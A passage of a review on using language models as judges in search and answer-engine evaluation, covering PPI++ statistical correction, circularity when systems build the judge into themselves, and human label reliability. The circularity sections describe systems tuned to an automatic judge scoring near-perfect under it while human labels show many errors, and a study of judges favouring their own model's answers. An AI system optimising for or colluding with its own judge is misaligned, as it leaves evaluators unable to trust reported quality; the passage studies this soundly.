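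The saving depends on how predictable the model's errors are, because a constant bias is easy to subtract. Suppose the model still passed 12 percentage points more citations than people did, but disagreed with them on 60 of the 200 citations instead of 36. The margin of error would grow to 7.5 points, and the researchers would do better to use the human labels alone.

A later version, PPI++, avoids this by adjusting how much weight the model's labels get. With the original 36 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.6. The corrected score becomes 68.8% with a margin of 5.4 points, about the same margin as 280 human labels would give alone. Even with unlimited model labels, the fraction by which the variance falls can't exceed the square of the correlation between the human and model labels. Here the correlation is 0.55, so the limit is about 30%. Halving the number of human labels would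 require a correlation of at least 0.71.

Better judges may help less than expected because the systems they judge are improving too. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a proof that correction can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

The method also needs a random sample of human labels from each system. At TREC 2025, the gap between the model's and the annotators' nugget scores varied by 13 points between runs, so a correction measured on one run could be badly wrong for another. The corrected score also depends on the annotators' standards, and will be too high if they are too lenient.

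### Circularity

The strongest disagreement is over whether models can replace human annotators altogether. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that models could replace them for scoring search runs at TREC. It used UMBRELA, which prompts a language model to label passages for relevance. The ranking of runs based on UMBRELA's labels had a tau correlation of 0.89 with the ranking based on human labels.

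Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that judging relevance and ranking search results are the same task. A developer can therefore build the judge, or something similar, into a search system, so that the judge scores its own judgments. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) offers some support for treating the tasks as interchangeable. In about 40% of cases, models designed to rank search results agreed with TREC's annotators at least as well as UMBRELA did.

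Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every system at TREC 2024 used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. The results did improve when scored with human labels. But tau among the top 60 systems fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40, which means seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

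The simulation is an extreme case because the systems used the exact labels they were later scored with. It also made the systems more alike, which would make them harder for any judge to rank but can't explain the inflated scores.

The same thing can happen with citations. Suppose the answer engine in the example deletes every citation that the model judge rejects. In the sample, 164 citations would remain, and people would pass 134 of them, or 82%. That is a real improvement on 70%, but the system would score 100% under the model judge. Only new human labels would show that nearly one citation in five was still bad.

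Clarke and Dietz also found that the judge had trouble ranking the best systems even without the simulation. Tau was only 0.51 among the top 20, so about a quarter of the pairs changed order. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (November 2026) also concluded that automatic judges, including its own, need more work before they can reliably rank high-performing systems. This is a serious limitation, because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

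*DoGMaTiQ* reports almost the same correlations for a subset of systems as for all of them. But the subset consists of runs that teams had given high priority, which aren't necessarily the highest-scoring ones.

### Are people a better standard?

Human labels contain mistakes too. In the TREC 2024 re-judging by Thakur and colleagues, a new annotator agreed with GPT-4o more often than with NIST's annotators. A tau of 0.89 is close to the 0.897 that Parry and colleagues found when they swapped one person's labels for another's, though on different data. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* had no second set of human labels, so it can't show whether two people would have agreed any better on the top 20 systems, and they might not have, because only 27 questions were judged by hand.

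Soboroff accepts that annotators make mistakes, but points out that a test based on one person's labels can't show that a model judges better than that person, because every improvement would count as an error. And if such a model existed, developers would put it in their search systems, which would bring back the circularity.

Annotators make mistakes, so their labels need checking, but this doesn't resolve the objection about circularity. Annotators' oversights mostly cancel out, whereas a system and a judge that use similar models may make the same mistakes, which would favour that system on every question.

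It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted contradictions in source passages, had models write answers from them, and asked judges to compare the answers with the original passages. For each answer, it compared the judge that used the same model that wrote it with judges that used other models. It found no robust evidence that judges broadly miss errors in their own model's answers. This is good evidence against simple favouritism, but the models writing the answers weren't trying to satisfy a judge.

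Using different models for writing and judging may help when systems incorporate parts of the evaluation. *DoGMaTiQ* held up in such a test when it combined nuggets based on source documents with a model from another family. But Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Insider Knowledge* that even human-written nuggets don't fully protect an evaluation if developers know or can predict parts of it.

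*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) takes a middle position, in which model judges help researchers make better use of limited human time. A team with 30 versions of an answer engine could use a model to drop the weakest 20, since its rankings are most reliable for the weakest systems. People could then label the other ten versions' answers to the same questions. Cost may be less of an obstacle to human labelling than it seems, at least for comparing whole answers, since Gienapp and colleagues paid their crowd workers little per judgement.
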